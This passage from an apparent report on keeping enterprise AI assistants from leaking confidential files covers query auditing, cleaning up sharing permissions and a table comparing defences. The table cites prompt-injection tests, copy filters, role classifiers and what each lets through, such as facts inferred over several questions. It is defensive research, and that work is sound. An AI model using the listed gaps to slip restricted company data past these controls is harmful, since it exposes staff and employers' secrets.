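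The surveys by Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have no separate category for such auditing. Someone may have tested it under a broader heading such as access control, but it doesn't seem to be an established line of research for assistants.

The old difficulties would carry over. The list of protected facts would add a new one, because that single file would hold the company's most sensitive secrets. False alarms would also be common. If 300 people in Leeds each ask ten questions a day and the auditor wrongly blocks 1% of them, it refuses 30 harmless questions daily.

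The auditor could keep its refusals from revealing secrets by applying one rule to all eight of the company's offices, such as having the assistant refuse to combine lease, recruitment and consultation records. Dana would then learn nothing from a refusal about Leeds, because she would get the same refusal about Bristol. But the facilities team would lose ordinary summaries it needs, and Dana could still open the files and combine them herself.

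### Correcting loose permissions

Every fixed check enforces the permissions it receives, even when they are wrong. The published accounts of oversharing in Copilot recommend correcting the permissions, but they don't measure leaks before and after the correction.

The main cost is staff time. If a company has 50,000 sharing links and each takes two minutes to judge, the review takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Reviewing only half the links may bring much less than half the benefit, because an assistant searches all the files that remain open, and one open copy of the redundancy list is enough to expose it. It makes sense to start with the most sensitive folders and with links that work for the whole organisation.

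A model could help find those files. In the clinic experiment, models were fairly good at recognising how sensitive a document was but poor at deciding who should read it. So a model could flag a cost spreadsheet in an open folder to its owner, who would then choose who can read it. Thornton and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for labels but haven't tested it. Owners will sometimes remove people who need access, and some of those people will ask colleagues to email them copies.

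### The defences compared

The defences protect against different leaks, so the results in this table do not form a ranking.

| Defence | Leak it addresses | Best evidence | Cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting loose permissions | Oversharing | Vendors and consultants recommend it, without before-and-after figures | Staff time, and some people lose access they need | Anything inferred from properly shared files |
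| Permission check before the model reads | Restricted passages in the model's context | None of Arceo and Narsing's 90 prompt injections got past it | Keeping permission data correct and current | Stale or wrong permissions, ranking signals, inference |
| Checking every reader | Answers that reach a mixed audience | No forbidden items in 200,000 simulated contexts | Withholds useful material from large groups | Inference, people who join later, forwarded emails |
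| Encrypting stored embeddings | Theft of the search index | A text-overlap score for one attack fell from 83 to 12 | A few milliseconds per search | Probably attacks that undo the encryption first |
| Filter for copied text | Word-for-word copying | 20-token copies fell to zero | Changes 7–17% of ordinary answers | 48.3% of facts after three questions |
| Model that judges questions by role | Questions outside someone's role | F1 of 0.89, against 0.93–0.94 for a simple filter | At least three model passes per question | About 9% of forbidden questions |
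| Control inside the model | Restricted details the model has already read | Leaks fell from about 97% to 0.0% and 2.5% | Training for each permission level | Unknown against attackers who adapt |
| Instruction not to overshare | Needless personal details in messages | Three of five models named the attribute in under 1% of cases | Almost none | Hints, which let a reader guess in 16–25% of cases with those three models |
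| Checklist for agents | Records opened before the agent has checked the rules | Pass rates rose from 31–86% to 97–100% | Someone must know the conditions | Conditions nobody listed |
| Gate with rules written by people | Documents sent to the wrong person | All 2,520 decisions matched the policy | Labelling every document | Wrong labels, and whatever the model already knows |
| Policies translated into database queries | Data released against a written policy | No leakage if the translation is correct | Checking translations, and turning text into tables | Wrong translations and undeclared connections |
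| Differential privacy in retrieval | The influence of any one document | Hundreds of answers with a budget near 10 | Retires the most-used documents | Odds may shift by a factor of 22,000, and facts spread over many files |
| Query auditing | Inference over several questions | Tests of partial versions only | Logs, refusals and a list of secrets | Answers that colleagues share with each other |
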